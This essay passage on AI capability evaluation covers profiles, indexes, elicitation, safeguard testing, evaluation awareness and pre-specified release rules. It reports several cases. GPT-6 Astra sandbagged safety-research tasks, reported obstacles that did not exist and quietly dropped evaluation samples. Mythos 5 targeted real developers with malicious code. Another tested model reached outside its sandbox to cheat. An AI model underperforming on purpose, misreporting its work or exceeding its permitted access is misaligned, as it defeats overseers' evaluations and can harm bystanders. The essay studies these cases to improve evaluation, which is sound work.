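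Prunty and colleagues kept items with several demands and modelled how the demands combine. Strengths might make up for weaknesses, or the weakest ability might decide the outcome. Suppose the model in the earlier example has an ability of 3.5 in both logic and biology, and an item demands level 3 in logic and level 5 in biology. Averaging the two margins gives a 27 per cent chance of success, while counting only the lower one gives 5 per cent. Prunty and colleagues chose a rule in between that gives more weight to the lower margin, which puts the chance at about 9 per cent.

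To choose the rule, they ran a recovery analysis, in which they simulated answers from 20 artificial test-takers with known abilities and checked whether the method could estimate those abilities from the answers. The correlation between true and estimated ability fell as low as 0.61 in one dimension with plain averaging, but averaged 0.84 and never fell below 0.76 with the rule they chose.

The method recovered the shape of a profile well, with a correlation of 0.92 between true and estimated strengths and weaknesses. But when it fitted each test-taker separately, it estimated overall ability poorly, with a correlation of only 0.12. Fitting all 20 together, with a shared baseline, raised that correlation to 0.98. A developer using this version of the method would therefore need to analyse a new model alongside others to learn how capable it is overall.

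Prunty and colleagues used the same assumptions to simulate the answers and to analyse them, so even the good results show only that the method works if those assumptions are true. They left open whether demands in real tasks combine as the method assumes.

The authors then profiled six systems from Google and OpenAI. All six were strongest in factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning, reasoning about how to use objects, and keeping track of objects out of view. The best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, stood out mainly in planning and in combining information, and much less in knowledge.

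To connect the profiles to work, the authors asked 410 employees which abilities their main activities relied on and weighted each system's ability levels by their answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in all 18 activities. These scores rank the systems but do not show how likely any of them is to do the work properly, because the employees rated how important each ability was, not how much of it the work required. A release decision requires information about the level of ability needed, because it depends on whether the model can complete a dangerous step at all.

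The items were also rather easy. None reached level 5 in any of the eight dimensions, and few reached level 4. In language, 97 per cent were at level 1 or 2. A set like this can help an office decide what to delegate, but it is of little use for measuring the upper limits of a frontier model.

### What a single number can and cannot do

Unlike a profile, an index sums up a model's ability in one figure. The best known, the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Researchers can build such an index with the same S-shaped curve, but they estimate the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models together, using results from many models.

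A single index of general ability is useful for tracking trends. It can put old benchmarks that current models have mastered on the same scale as new ones that older models could not attempt, so readers can see whether progress is speeding up. It also makes models easy to compare, and a developer could treat a large jump in the index as a reason to repeat its tests for dangerous capabilities.

Prunty and colleagues' results give some support to going further and relying on a single score. Their six systems had similarly shaped profiles, and the ranking hardly changed between activities, so a single score would have put them in nearly the same order. The exceptions were social activities. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, rose to the top of the middle group for building rapport. A developer worried about persuasion would want to know that but couldn't learn it from an overall score.

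The main problem with using an index for release decisions is that models with equal scores can have different dangerous abilities. One model might be excellent at finding software flaws but mediocre at biology, while another with the same score is the reverse. The first would need restrictions on cybersecurity work and the second would need filters on biological questions. A developer who saw only the index would have no reason to treat them differently, and might approve the second because the first had caused no harm.

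Zhou and colleagues point out that when an index is fitted to many models, its results can shift as new models are added. This is another drawback of using such an index as a record, since a profile's claims about one model should not change because a competitor released another.

### Using the scales in a release decision

Zhou's method is better suited to the general entries in a profile, because it fits each model separately and its levels have a meaning outside the test. But two gaps limit how much a release decision can rely on those entries.

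Neither study validated its scales on dangerous capabilities. Zhou and colleagues drew their items mainly from examinations, mathematics, science, medical calculation and reasoning about time. They left out tasks that need long answers or have several valid ones, because these are hard to grade automatically. Breaking into a network takes many steps, can succeed in several ways and depends on how the target responds. Forecasting success at it from examination questions requires more extrapolation than forecasting one question-and-answer benchmark from others, which already reduced accuracy for o1. Prunty and colleagues add that they tested models without the tools and external memory that people often give them, both of which can make up for a model's weaknesses.

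The second gap is in measuring frontier models. The strongest model in Zhou's 2025 paper was o1, from December 2024, and the strongest in Prunty's was Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers now release considerably more capable models, such as Claude Fable 5.2. Some ability scores in the 2025 paper were already above 5, where there are no more test items. Zhou also fits the curves with an artificial point at level 20, where success is assumed to be zero, and gives this point half the weight. The data show where a weak model's success falls off, but the estimate for a model that still does well at level 5 depends heavily on the assumption about level 20.

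Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric that would divide the hardest items into levels from 5 to 10 and above. This would help, but if a tenth as many people can answer the items at each successive level, then at around level 10 no living person could. Beyond that, raters would need another standard of difficulty, such as how long a team of specialists would take.

Developers could close much of the first gap themselves, because they already have private tests for hacking, biology and AI research. They could rate the test items with the rubrics, predict a model's scores from its general abilities, and publish how far off the predictions were. Until someone does this, a low general level should not count as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

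The scales can still help catch a misleadingly low result. If a model reaches level 5 in natural science, logic and planning but fails biology items that demand only level 3, the developer should check for poor prompts, missing tools and sandbagging before writing in the profile that the model cannot do the task.

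## How each entry is measured and how far to trust it

A model that has broken into a well-defended practice network without human help has the ability to do so, and the remaining doubt is about how often it succeeds. A failure proves much less, so an entry recording an inability needs more evidence.

### Where the evidence comes from

Developers combine several kinds of evidence because each has weaknesses. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used automated tests, expert red-teaming, outside evaluators and a survey of its own staff. It also compared snapshots of the model saved at different points in training. The evidence also included trials that measure uplift in people, but these bear more on the judgement of uplift than on the profile.

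In an automated test, software gives the model a fixed set of tasks and marks the results. Testers can repeat the test many times and run older models under the same conditions, so it is the best way to establish a success rate. But faulty tasks or marking can make the rate meaningless. Anthropic dropped one set of short computational biology tasks after it came to doubt the instructions and scoring. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) once misconfigured a hacking test so that no model could solve it. The model being tested tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. The score alone would have shown a failure and hidden this more worrying ability. AISI has since built a monitor that searches for cheating, but it treats the resulting counts as minimums because the monitor can miss cases. Testers therefore need to read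 some of the transcripts, the full records of what a model did, before they trust a surprisingly high or low score.

Expert red-teamers work with the model freely and look for ways to misuse it. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked more than a dozen specialists to rate the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4. A 0 meant it added nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, and a 4 meant it gave rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. The median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4. Experts can also notice faults that no marking scheme anticipates. Several complained that Mythos Preview proposed elaborate plans when simpler ones would work better, and that it stated guesses as confidently as established facts.

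Red-teaming ratings are limited by what the experts themselves know. Several experts concluded that the model helped most in areas the user knew least about, but one warned that this impression might arise partly because people miss errors outside their own field. If so, the ratings overstate the model's ability in the areas the experts are least able to check.

Outside evaluators can show that a result does not depend on the developer's test setup or its interest in a good outcome. They usually have less time and access than the developer, and may not get the version customers receive. Mowshowitz points out that METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research concerned a different, newer model that was still internal.

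Snapshots taken during training help testers judge whether a final score is plausible. If an ability rises steadily through training and then drops in the release candidate, something probably went wrong with the test or the model started refusing. Developers also look at trends from one model to the next. Anthropic argues that if overall AI progress has not sped up, the company can be reasonably sure that AI is not accelerating it. That inference could be wrong if AI were making up for a slowdown elsewhere. When progress does accelerate, as it did with Mythos Preview, the trend alone cannot show the cause. Anthropic attributed those gains to factors other than AI doing research, but was less confident in that conclusion than for any earlier model.

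Staff reports cover work that is too long or too varied for a test. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview for six weeks when the system card came out, long enough to see where it fell short of the company's researchers. Anthropic calls such reports inherently subjective and not necessarily reliable. People who use a model every day may also learn not to give it the tasks it does badly, and then overrate it.

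Agreement between two kinds of evidence is stronger support than agreement between two tests of the same kind. If a model fails two automated biology tests because both use the same poor tools, the second failure adds almost no evidence. If experts who work with the model directly find the same weakness, poor tools are a less likely explanation.

### Elicitation and the false "cannot"

Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing budget or fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task). When they make too little effort, the profile wrongly lists the model as unable to do something it can do.

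One of the AI research tests in Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview measures how much faster a model can make a piece of code run. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speed-up with eight hours of human work. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 190-fold with the standard scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work. With an experimental scaffold, it reached 427-fold. A tester who had tried only the standard scaffold would have concluded that Opus 4.6 fell just short of an eight-hour task, and might have thought Anthropic's models were getting worse at this kind of work, since the older Opus 4.5 had reached 252-fold.

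The amount of computing a model can use can matter as much as its tools. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that AISI limited one series of hacking tests to 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. A common limit makes it easier to compare models, but AISI acknowledged that this one understated what they could do. In other experiments it has allowed up to 100 million tokens, 40 times as many. If an entry records that a model failed within 2.5 million tokens, the model might still succeed for an attacker who can pay for more.

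The same AISI tests show why an entry should state the exact model version. About a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISI tested a newer version with the same name. The newer version completed Cooling Tower, a simulated network that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Anyone relying on an entry for the earlier version would have underestimated what the newer one could do.

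Refusals are another source of false negatives. A model that declines to answer a question about viruses scores the same as one that does not know the answer, so developers test helpful-only versions. Anthropic ran its automated biology tests on several snapshots of Mythos Preview and on a helpful-only version, then reported the highest score on each test. This rule is sensible for an entry about what the model cannot do, but less suitable for describing the released product, because the highest score may come from a version that no customer can use.

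Red-teaming takes too long to repeat on every snapshot. Anthropic's experts red-teamed a helpful-only version made from an earlier snapshot, and the company used automated scores to argue that this version was about as capable as the final model. The shortcut is reasonable, but an entry should mention it because the argument is weaker for abilities that the automated tests do not cover.

Testers can't try every prompt and tool, so a workable standard is to put in at least as much effort as the attacker in the threat model could. For a model behind filters, that might mean good prompts, common tools and a few thousand dollars of computing. For a model with open weights, it has to include fine-tuning. Testers should also record whether scores were still rising when they stopped. If doubling the budget from $500 to $1,000 raised the success rate from 10 to 18 per cent, they have not found the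 model's limit.

Even experienced testers make mistakes when measuring a model's capabilities. Anthropic admitted that, late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview, it discovered oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model.

### Results with and without safeguards

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should test each model both before and after adding safeguards, and publish both results. Tests without safeguards show what an attacker could gain by getting around them, whether by tricking the model, fine-tuning it or stealing the weights. Tests with safeguards show how hard that is in practice. If a developer publishes only the results with safeguards, readers may mistake a well-guarded model for a weak one. Readers still need those results to tell whether the safeguards work.

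The researchers tried this on four models from 2024. They did not have versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as requests a would-be attacker might make and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct on mild questions | Complied with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
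| o1 | 70–75% | under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | under 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 had about the same level of knowledge, so a profile of ability alone would not have distinguished them. The last three models refused about equally well, but o1 would have been the most dangerous of them if someone had removed its protections. Bowen and colleagues treat this as an illustration, not a safety assessment. They chose their cut-offs for "high" knowledge and compliance arbitrarily.

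The main result in a capability profile should be measured without safeguards, because that result shows what the model can do and stays the same when the developer changes its filters or considers a different form of release. The entry can also include the result with safeguards if it names the safeguards and the date. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability without safeguards, while the public version refuses to write working attacks, according to Finance.ua's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra*.

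Testing without safeguards carries risks. In July 2026 AISI ran seven models on two simulated company networks, with the developers' filters off for at least the two models that misbehaved. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Mythos 5 mistook two real software developers for part of the exercise and tried to get malicious code accepted into a real project. The attempt failed, and AISI found no harm from it. AISI is now adding real-time monitoring and tighter network controls to its tests. The network controls can affect results, since a model without internet access may do worse than an attacker's copy would, so each entry should list them among its test conditions.

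### When the objective tests run out

A saturated test, with scores near the maximum, can still support an entry saying that a model has an ability, but it can no longer show that the ability falls short of some dangerous level, which developers often want to establish.

Mythos Preview reached that point on many tests at once. It exceeded the best human performance on every task in Anthropic's set of automated AI research tests, which the company had previously used to rule out dangerous ability. On a set of virology questions with images, it scored 0.57, while experts averaged 0.22. Anthropic had conceded in February that one threshold needed more subjective assessment, and by April it acknowledged the same about its judgements of capability in general. It was left with trends, which it called noisy and backward-looking, and its staff's impressions.

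Later cards in 2026 dealt with this in three main ways. One was to compare less capable models with earlier ones. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 in May and Claude Sonnet 5 in June did not advance its capability frontier, and that Claude Opus 5 in July was not more capable overall than Fable 5. Such comparisons depend on the earlier judgement, and they don't help when a developer releases its strongest model yet.

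GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on a hacking test called ExploitBench, up from 78.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because that test could no longer measure improvement, OpenAI turned to harder ones. On ExploitGym, Astra scored 42.4 per cent and Sol 30.3, so this test can measure differences between models, at least for a while. But Astra's score is reassuring only if the tasks it failed represent abilities an attacker would need, and the score alone does not show that.

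Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 with open-ended exercises graded by experts. Participants had 16 hours to complete a demanding project with the model's help. One scenario involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and the other involved rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants, 13 in one scenario and 14 in the other said they could not have finished in time without the model.

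A measure such as working days saved has no maximum, so it cannot saturate as a percentage can. But it depends on participants' estimates of what they could have done alone, which may be wrong. The feasibility scores are probably better evidence about the model's limits. No report scored above 3 out of 10, so a stronger model has plenty of room to score higher.

Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher biology threshold, but complains that nobody outside the company knows what result would have changed it. He also doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. Anthropic could fix the first problem by stating beforehand which feasibility score would matter. The second would be harder to fix. When OpenAI launched Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, similarly said that the more capable models become, the harder it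 is to understand exactly what they can do (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*).

### The ceiling and the floor

A model's ceiling is the best it can do, and its floor is what it can do reliably. Most tests of dangerous capabilities try to measure the ceiling, but a model with a very high ceiling can still fail at simple things.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured both. The researchers, all at Google, wrote 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into families of four similar ones. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly, and each could get at least one right answer in every family. But when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and similar questions, the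 five averaged 86 per cent. Weaker models had a much larger gap between the two measures, up to 80 percentage points.

Kelly and colleagues built the families around questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, so these figures do not mean that leading models fail a seventh of all easy tasks. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers were in visual perception, so a text-only model may be more reliable than the average suggests. The study still shows that a model can score well on single tries and be inconsistent when tried repeatedly.

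The difference follows from arithmetic. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, and the chance that all ten succeed is *p*¹⁰.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Almost never |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
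| 97% | Almost certain | 74% |

Real attempts are not fully independent because a model often repeats the same mistake. Retries therefore help somewhat less than the middle column suggests, and long runs of success are somewhat more common than the last column suggests.

For misuse, the ceiling usually matters more. Someone looking for a flaw in software can run the model many times, needs only one working attack, and can test each one by running it. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten is therefore dangerous in the wrong hands. The 3 successes in 10 on Cooling Tower are enough to establish a serious ability, even though they would be a poor record for an employee.

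For ordinary reliability, a model's worst performance matters more than its best. A company that lets a model process invoices without checking the results needs it to be right nearly every time.

Some harms depend on how reliably a model performs as well as on its best performance. An intruder whose first failed attempt alerts the defenders may not get a second. A beginner who follows bad laboratory advice may be unable to tell which step was wrong. A misaligned model sabotaging research over many months would have to avoid detection repeatedly. Testers should use the threat model to decide whether the attacker could easily retry and would recognise success, then report best or reliable performance accordingly. Readers can work out either figure if the entry gives the number of attempts and successes.

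### Tests that models recognise

Everything so far assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere, which has become harder to defend. In 96 per cent of runs in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

A model that considers whether it is being tested may decide that it isn't, or may behave the same way regardless. Anthropic's own figure is closer to what a reader needs. The company examined the model's internal activity during simulated conversations and found that awareness of a test shaped a real choice in 43 per cent of conversations for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company did not report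 how the choices changed, or by how much. Without that, nobody can correct for the effect. The conversations tested the model's conduct, so the figure may be quite different for tests of ability.

The main worry for a capability profile is that a model does worse in tests than it could. As of December 2025, AISI had found that some models could strategically underperform when prompted to, but it had no evidence of models attempting this unprompted, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026).

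In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its researchers had noticed GPT-6 Astra sometimes abandoning working solutions or reporting obstacles that did not exist when it worked on safety research. To check, they built pairs of programming tasks that differed only in names, comments and documentation, so that one looked like safety research and the other like capabilities research. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items in the safety versions and 16 per cent in the capabilities versions. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes OpenAI's admission that its monitors had not flagged the behaviour as misalignment.

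OpenAI's simplest explanation for the gap is excessive caution, and Astra was probably not trying to look weak. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese account of the findings, says that the gap remained at 5 percentage points after OpenAI removed open refusals. It fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI also removed every case in which the model's written reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding its abilities to influence decisions about its release, but it could not rule out motives that the model had not written down.

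The model's motive matters a great deal for judging its alignment, but much less for a capability entry. A developer that had tested Astra only on tasks labelled as safety research would have underestimated its programming ability by more than a third, whatever the motive. Tests of dangerous capabilities are especially prone to such underestimates, because their subject matter could easily raise the same kind of doubt.

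Astra's behaviour could also distort evidence about other models. In some cases it left samples out of a safety evaluation without clearly telling the researchers. When a developer uses one model to build, run or grade tests of another, a fault in the first can make the second's profile inaccurate.

A small drop in scores can now be hard to explain. Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the newer Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some biology tests and showed more signs of recognising evaluations. He worries that it may have underperformed deliberately, though an ordinary loss of skill during further training would look much the same.

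Test recognition weakens an entry far less when the entry records that a model has an ability. A model cannot fake breaking into a network when testers can inspect the result, and the break-in still shows the ability even if the model believed the network was simulated. AISI takes a similar view of bad conduct. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), its study of the July incident, advises evaluators to count such conduct as important evidence even when the model appears to believe that nothing is real. The study found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated, and that it frequently attacked in settings where, when asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed.

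### Writing the doubt into the entry

For each entry, testers should estimate how likely the test was to miss the ability, and base their confidence in the entry on that estimate. A general warning that "the model may recognise tests" would not help, because it would apply to every entry.

Suppose that, before testing, a model is thought equally likely to have or lack an ability, and that a model without it would always fail the test. If the test misses a real ability 5 per cent of the time, a failure raises the probability that the model lacks it to 95 per cent (0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05)). If the test misses it 20 per cent of the time, that probability is 83 per cent, and if it misses it 40 per cent of the time, only 71 per cent. Repeating the test does not help much if the same fault, such as a missing tool or a reluctance to do the task, affects every attempt.

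Testers can reduce this doubt by varying the test conditions. They can repeat OpenAI's comparison of matched tasks that are framed differently, add a second scaffold, or fine-tune the model on similar problems. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also experimented with suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested. The entry deserves more confidence if the score barely changes under any of these conditions. If the score changes a lot, the highest result is the better guide to ability, provided the testers have checked for cheating.

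The following invented entry records an absence of ability in this way.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model cannot carry a four-week machine learning project from a research question to a usable result without human help |
| Level | Fewer than one attempt in ten succeeds |
| Test conditions | Helpful-only version; no output filters; two scaffolds; up to $5,000 of computing per attempt; no fine-tuning |
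| Evidence | 1 success in 60 attempts at 12 projects; no improvement after the first $3,000; six researchers who used the model for a month reported the same weaknesses |
| Signs of test recognition | The model raised the possibility of a test in 41 of 60 transcripts; on shorter matched tasks presented as ordinary product work, it scored 4 percentage points higher |
| Help from other models | Another model graded the results; two researchers checked 20 of them by hand and agreed with 19 |
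| Confidence | About 70 per cent; the main doubts are the lack of fine-tuning and the gap on matched tasks |
| Refuting observation | Success in at least 12 of 60 attempts at fresh projects, under these conditions or with better elicitation |
| Date and model version | 20 November 2026; build 3.4, the candidate for release |

Two of these rows are not among the seven basic fields. Their contents could go under evidence, but separate rows make omissions visible. A developer that never looked for signs of test recognition, for example, would have to write "not checked". The refuting observation explicitly allows better elicitation, so an outside tester who gets the model to succeed with a new scaffold has shown that the entry is wrong, even if the model would still fail the developer's own test.

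## Fixing claims and decision rules before the results are known

Pre-specification means writing down the dimensions, predictions and decision rules before the test results are known. The invented entry on four-week research projects, for example, gives 12 successes in 60 attempts as the result that would refute it. That threshold deserves more trust if the testers chose it before they ran the model, because testers who already know the result can choose a threshold it doesn't reach. If they had seen 14 successes, they could have chosen 20 and kept the same claim. Developers practise parts of pre-specification, and Anthropic has deliberately given up some of it.

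### What testers can write in advance

Testers can fill in much of an entry before they have any evidence. For the research-project entry, they might have written this:

| Written before testing | Example |
|---|---|
| Dimension | Running a machine learning project for weeks without human help |
| Expected level | 1 to 5 successes in 60 attempts |
| Tests | 12 projects with five attempts at each; two scaffolds; up to $5,000 of computing per attempt |
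| Decision rule | 5 successes or fewer: record the ability as absent. 12 or more: treat it as present and strengthen monitoring before wide internal use. 6 to 11: strengthen monitoring now and run 60 more attempts |

A result far below the expected level may be misleadingly low, for example if testers predicted 30 successes in 50 and got 8. A high level on the general scales can also be a sign that a low result is misleading. Over several models, comparing the predictions with the results also shows how well a developer understands what it is building.

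The decision rule has to be set before the results are known because people can fit a standard to almost any score. Suppose a model solves 22 of 50 tasks two weeks before launch. Its developer could reasonably argue that anything under 25 is safe because a real attacker would need to succeed at least half the time. A more cautious colleague could defend a limit of 20 just as well. Pressure to launch on time could then determine which limit they choose, even if everyone is honest.

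A developer can also choose which test counts after seeing the results. Suppose a dangerous model has a 6 per cent chance of looking harmless on any one test. If the developer runs three independent tests, the chance that the model looks harmless on at least one of them is about 17 per cent.

A rule written down early can still be a bad one. A limit of 25, for example, may be too lenient no matter when the developer chooses it. But if outsiders see the limit before the results, they can object while the developer still has no stake in a particular number.

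### Predictions before testing and training

The closest current practice is in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework Version 2*. At a stage called "Anticipate", Meta's staff set out what they expect a new model to be able to do, how they plan to deploy it, what people will use it for and how much computing it will need. They compare this outline with Meta's and other companies' existing models and pick a "reference class" of comparable ones. Meta also tests the models in this class. During development, it tracks the new model's performance against expectations, and an unexpected gain can trigger further tests.

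Including the planned deployment at this stage is sensible, since open weights require more demanding tests. But Meta does not promise to publish its expectations. Its detailed description of the preparedness report for each release includes results for the comparable models and the reasons for the decision, but not the original predictions. Meta also has no fixed set of evaluations, because it expects the right tests to change as models improve. Outsiders therefore cannot check the forecast Meta's staff make in advance, and the framework does not specify which test results would change the decision.

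In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) proposed that developers share such forecasts even earlier. Before a large training run, a company would state how capable it expects the model to be and whether the model will approach any risk threshold. It would also give the planned dates, computing power and training data, and say which teams will test the model and how much time they will have.

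Governments could check these figures against each other. More computing and more data usually produce a more capable model, so a company that announced an enormous training run but predicted hardly any new ability would need to explain why. After training, anyone with the forecast could compare it with the test results and check whether the company provided the testers and the weeks of testing it had promised.

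Belfield expects companies to object that this is burdensome and reveals commercial secrets. He replies that they already have the information, since a company wouldn't spend so much on a training run without a plan, and that they could give the sensitive parts only to their home governments. For predictions and decision rules, a company could instead publish a digital fingerprint of the file before testing, which is a short code computed from its contents, and then publish the file itself at release. Competitors would learn nothing before release, and readers could then confirm that nobody had altered the predictions.

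Belfield's proposal covers forecasts but not decision rules. A company could correctly predict that its model would approach a threshold and still decide afterwards what counted as crossing it.

### A decision rule in numbers

Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it can complete a certain kind of task half the time. It adopts the rule "rule out the capability if the model solves fewer than 20 of 50 tasks". A model with a true success rate of 50 per cent will solve 25 on average, but it can be unlucky. If the tasks are independent, the chance that it solves 19 or fewer is

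P(19 or fewer) = Σ C(50, *k*) × 0.5⁵⁰, for *k* from 0 to 19

where C(50, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* tasks it solves. The sum is about 0.059, so the developer would wrongly clear such a model 5.9 per cent of the time, or about once in 17 tests.

The rule can also block a model that should be cleared. Suppose the developer would be content to release a model that succeeds 30 per cent of the time. That model will sometimes solve 20 or more tasks by chance and fail to be cleared. The table shows how both errors depend on the number of tasks and the cut-off.

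| Tasks | Rule out if the model solves fewer than | Model with a 50% success rate wrongly cleared | Model with a 30% success rate not cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 11.5% | 18.9% |
| 50 | 20 | 5.9% | 8.5% |
| 100 | 40 | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| 50 | 15 | 0.1% | 55.3% |
| 50 | 25 | 44.4% | 0.2% |

Adding tasks lowers both error rates, while moving the cut-off lowers one and raises the other. Under the rule in the last row, which the developer with the imminent launch preferred, a dangerous model has almost an even chance of being cleared.

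Weak elicitation causes more wrong clearances than bad luck does. Suppose a model could solve half the tasks, but a missing tool makes it fail a fifth of those. It then solves 40 per cent of the tasks on average, and the developer wrongly clears it 45 per cent of the time. If the missing tool makes it fail three-tenths of the tasks it could solve, it averages 35 per cent and is wrongly cleared 73 per cent of the time. Doubling the number of tasks to 100, with a cut-off of 40, raises the second figure to about 83 per cent, because the developer is measuring the wrong success rate more precisely.

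A developer that suspects its test misses a fifth of the successes could lower the cut-off to 15 of 50. If the suspicion is right, the chance of wrongly clearing the dangerous model would fall back to 5.4 per cent, and the harmless model, with a 30 per cent success rate, would fail to be cleared about 20 per cent of the time. If the test misses nothing, the harmless model would fail to be cleared more than half the time. Improving elicitation usually has fewer drawbacks than lowering the cut-off. A decision rule should therefore specify the tools, budget and number of attempts along with the cut-off, because otherwise testers could meet the rule by trying less hard.

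The danger level in the example also depends on the threat model. If an attacker can retry freely, a 10 per cent success rate may be enough to do harm, and a model with that rate would almost always pass under the cut-off of 20. To keep the chance of wrongly clearing such a model below 4 per cent, the developer could clear only models that solved at most one of the 50 tasks.

### The missing numbers in developers' reports

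Zach Stein-Perlman complained in the June 2025 AI Lab Watch critique that developers did not say which results would have shown danger. OpenAI, for example, ruled out dangerous hacking ability partly because its models could not "sufficiently succeed" in professional-level exercises. Its Deep Research model had solved 70 per cent of them, and OpenAI did not say what score would have been sufficient. Anthropic named simulated networks as a key indicator for the same risk. Its earlier model Claude Sonnet 3.7 had passed two of the three, and Anthropic ruled out the danger for Claude Opus 4 while reporting only that the new model did generally better on all of them.

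He also found a case where Anthropic seemed to change its standard. When it assessed Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic declared one set of biology questions saturated and no longer valid for ruling a capability out. In its report on the Claude 4 models, it wrote that the models were below the threshold on those questions, without mentioning that it had earlier set the test aside. There may have been a good reason, but someone who read only the later report would not have known about the earlier decision.

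Stein-Perlman thought it should be easy for companies to explain their results and what would change their minds. The 2026 documents address part of his criticism. Meta promises to explain the purpose of each set of evaluations, include human experts' scores where it has them, and justify the risk level it assigns. Anthropic's thresholds now include figures, such as a doubling in the pace of AI progress. But those figures don't determine a test score, and the higher biology threshold still has no published cut-off, which Mowshowitz complained about in the case of Mythos 5.2.

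### Anthropic's case against fixed rules

Anthropic's omission is partly deliberate. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's original 2023 policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The policy also specified tests in advance. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced these tests with a requirement that its staff argue that each model was far enough below the thresholds. It made this change because, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or indicate danger well before a model is actually dangerous, and the company's most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand.

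In the first year, for example, Anthropic replaced the autonomy tasks named in its policy with ones it thought better, and the policy was ambiguous about whether this required an amendment. In another domain, Anthropic did not design its tests to establish the safety margin the policy specified, because nobody knew how to predict one with confidence.

These difficulties are real, but they are a better reason to revise a plan openly than to have no plan. Medical researchers register a trial's plan in advance and often have to depart from it. They are expected to report any departure and the reason for it, so readers can judge whether the change affected the result.

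Anthropic made the larger change in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and said that the company could not commit to following those industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also wrote that it could not yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold.

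Anthropic defended the rewrite mainly by citing its own experience with fixed thresholds. It had expected reaching a threshold to be a clear event that it could use to persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, its models entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

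Anthropic's other two reasons were that governments had moved slowly and were more interested in competitiveness, and that some of the protections its old policy implied for later models might be impossible for one company to provide. RAND, an American research institute, has described a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible", and thinks that meeting it will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept its old structure by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

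The ambiguity is a strong objection to a rule with only two outcomes, but a weaker one if the rule also includes a response to results in between. Suppose the developer in the numerical example clears a model that solves fewer than 15 of 50 tasks, treats the capability as present at 25 or more, and in between applies the safeguards while it runs more tests. It would then clear the model with a 50 per cent success rate only 0.1 per cent of the time. About 44 per cent of the time, the result would be ambiguous and the developer would follow its plan to apply the safeguards and keep testing.

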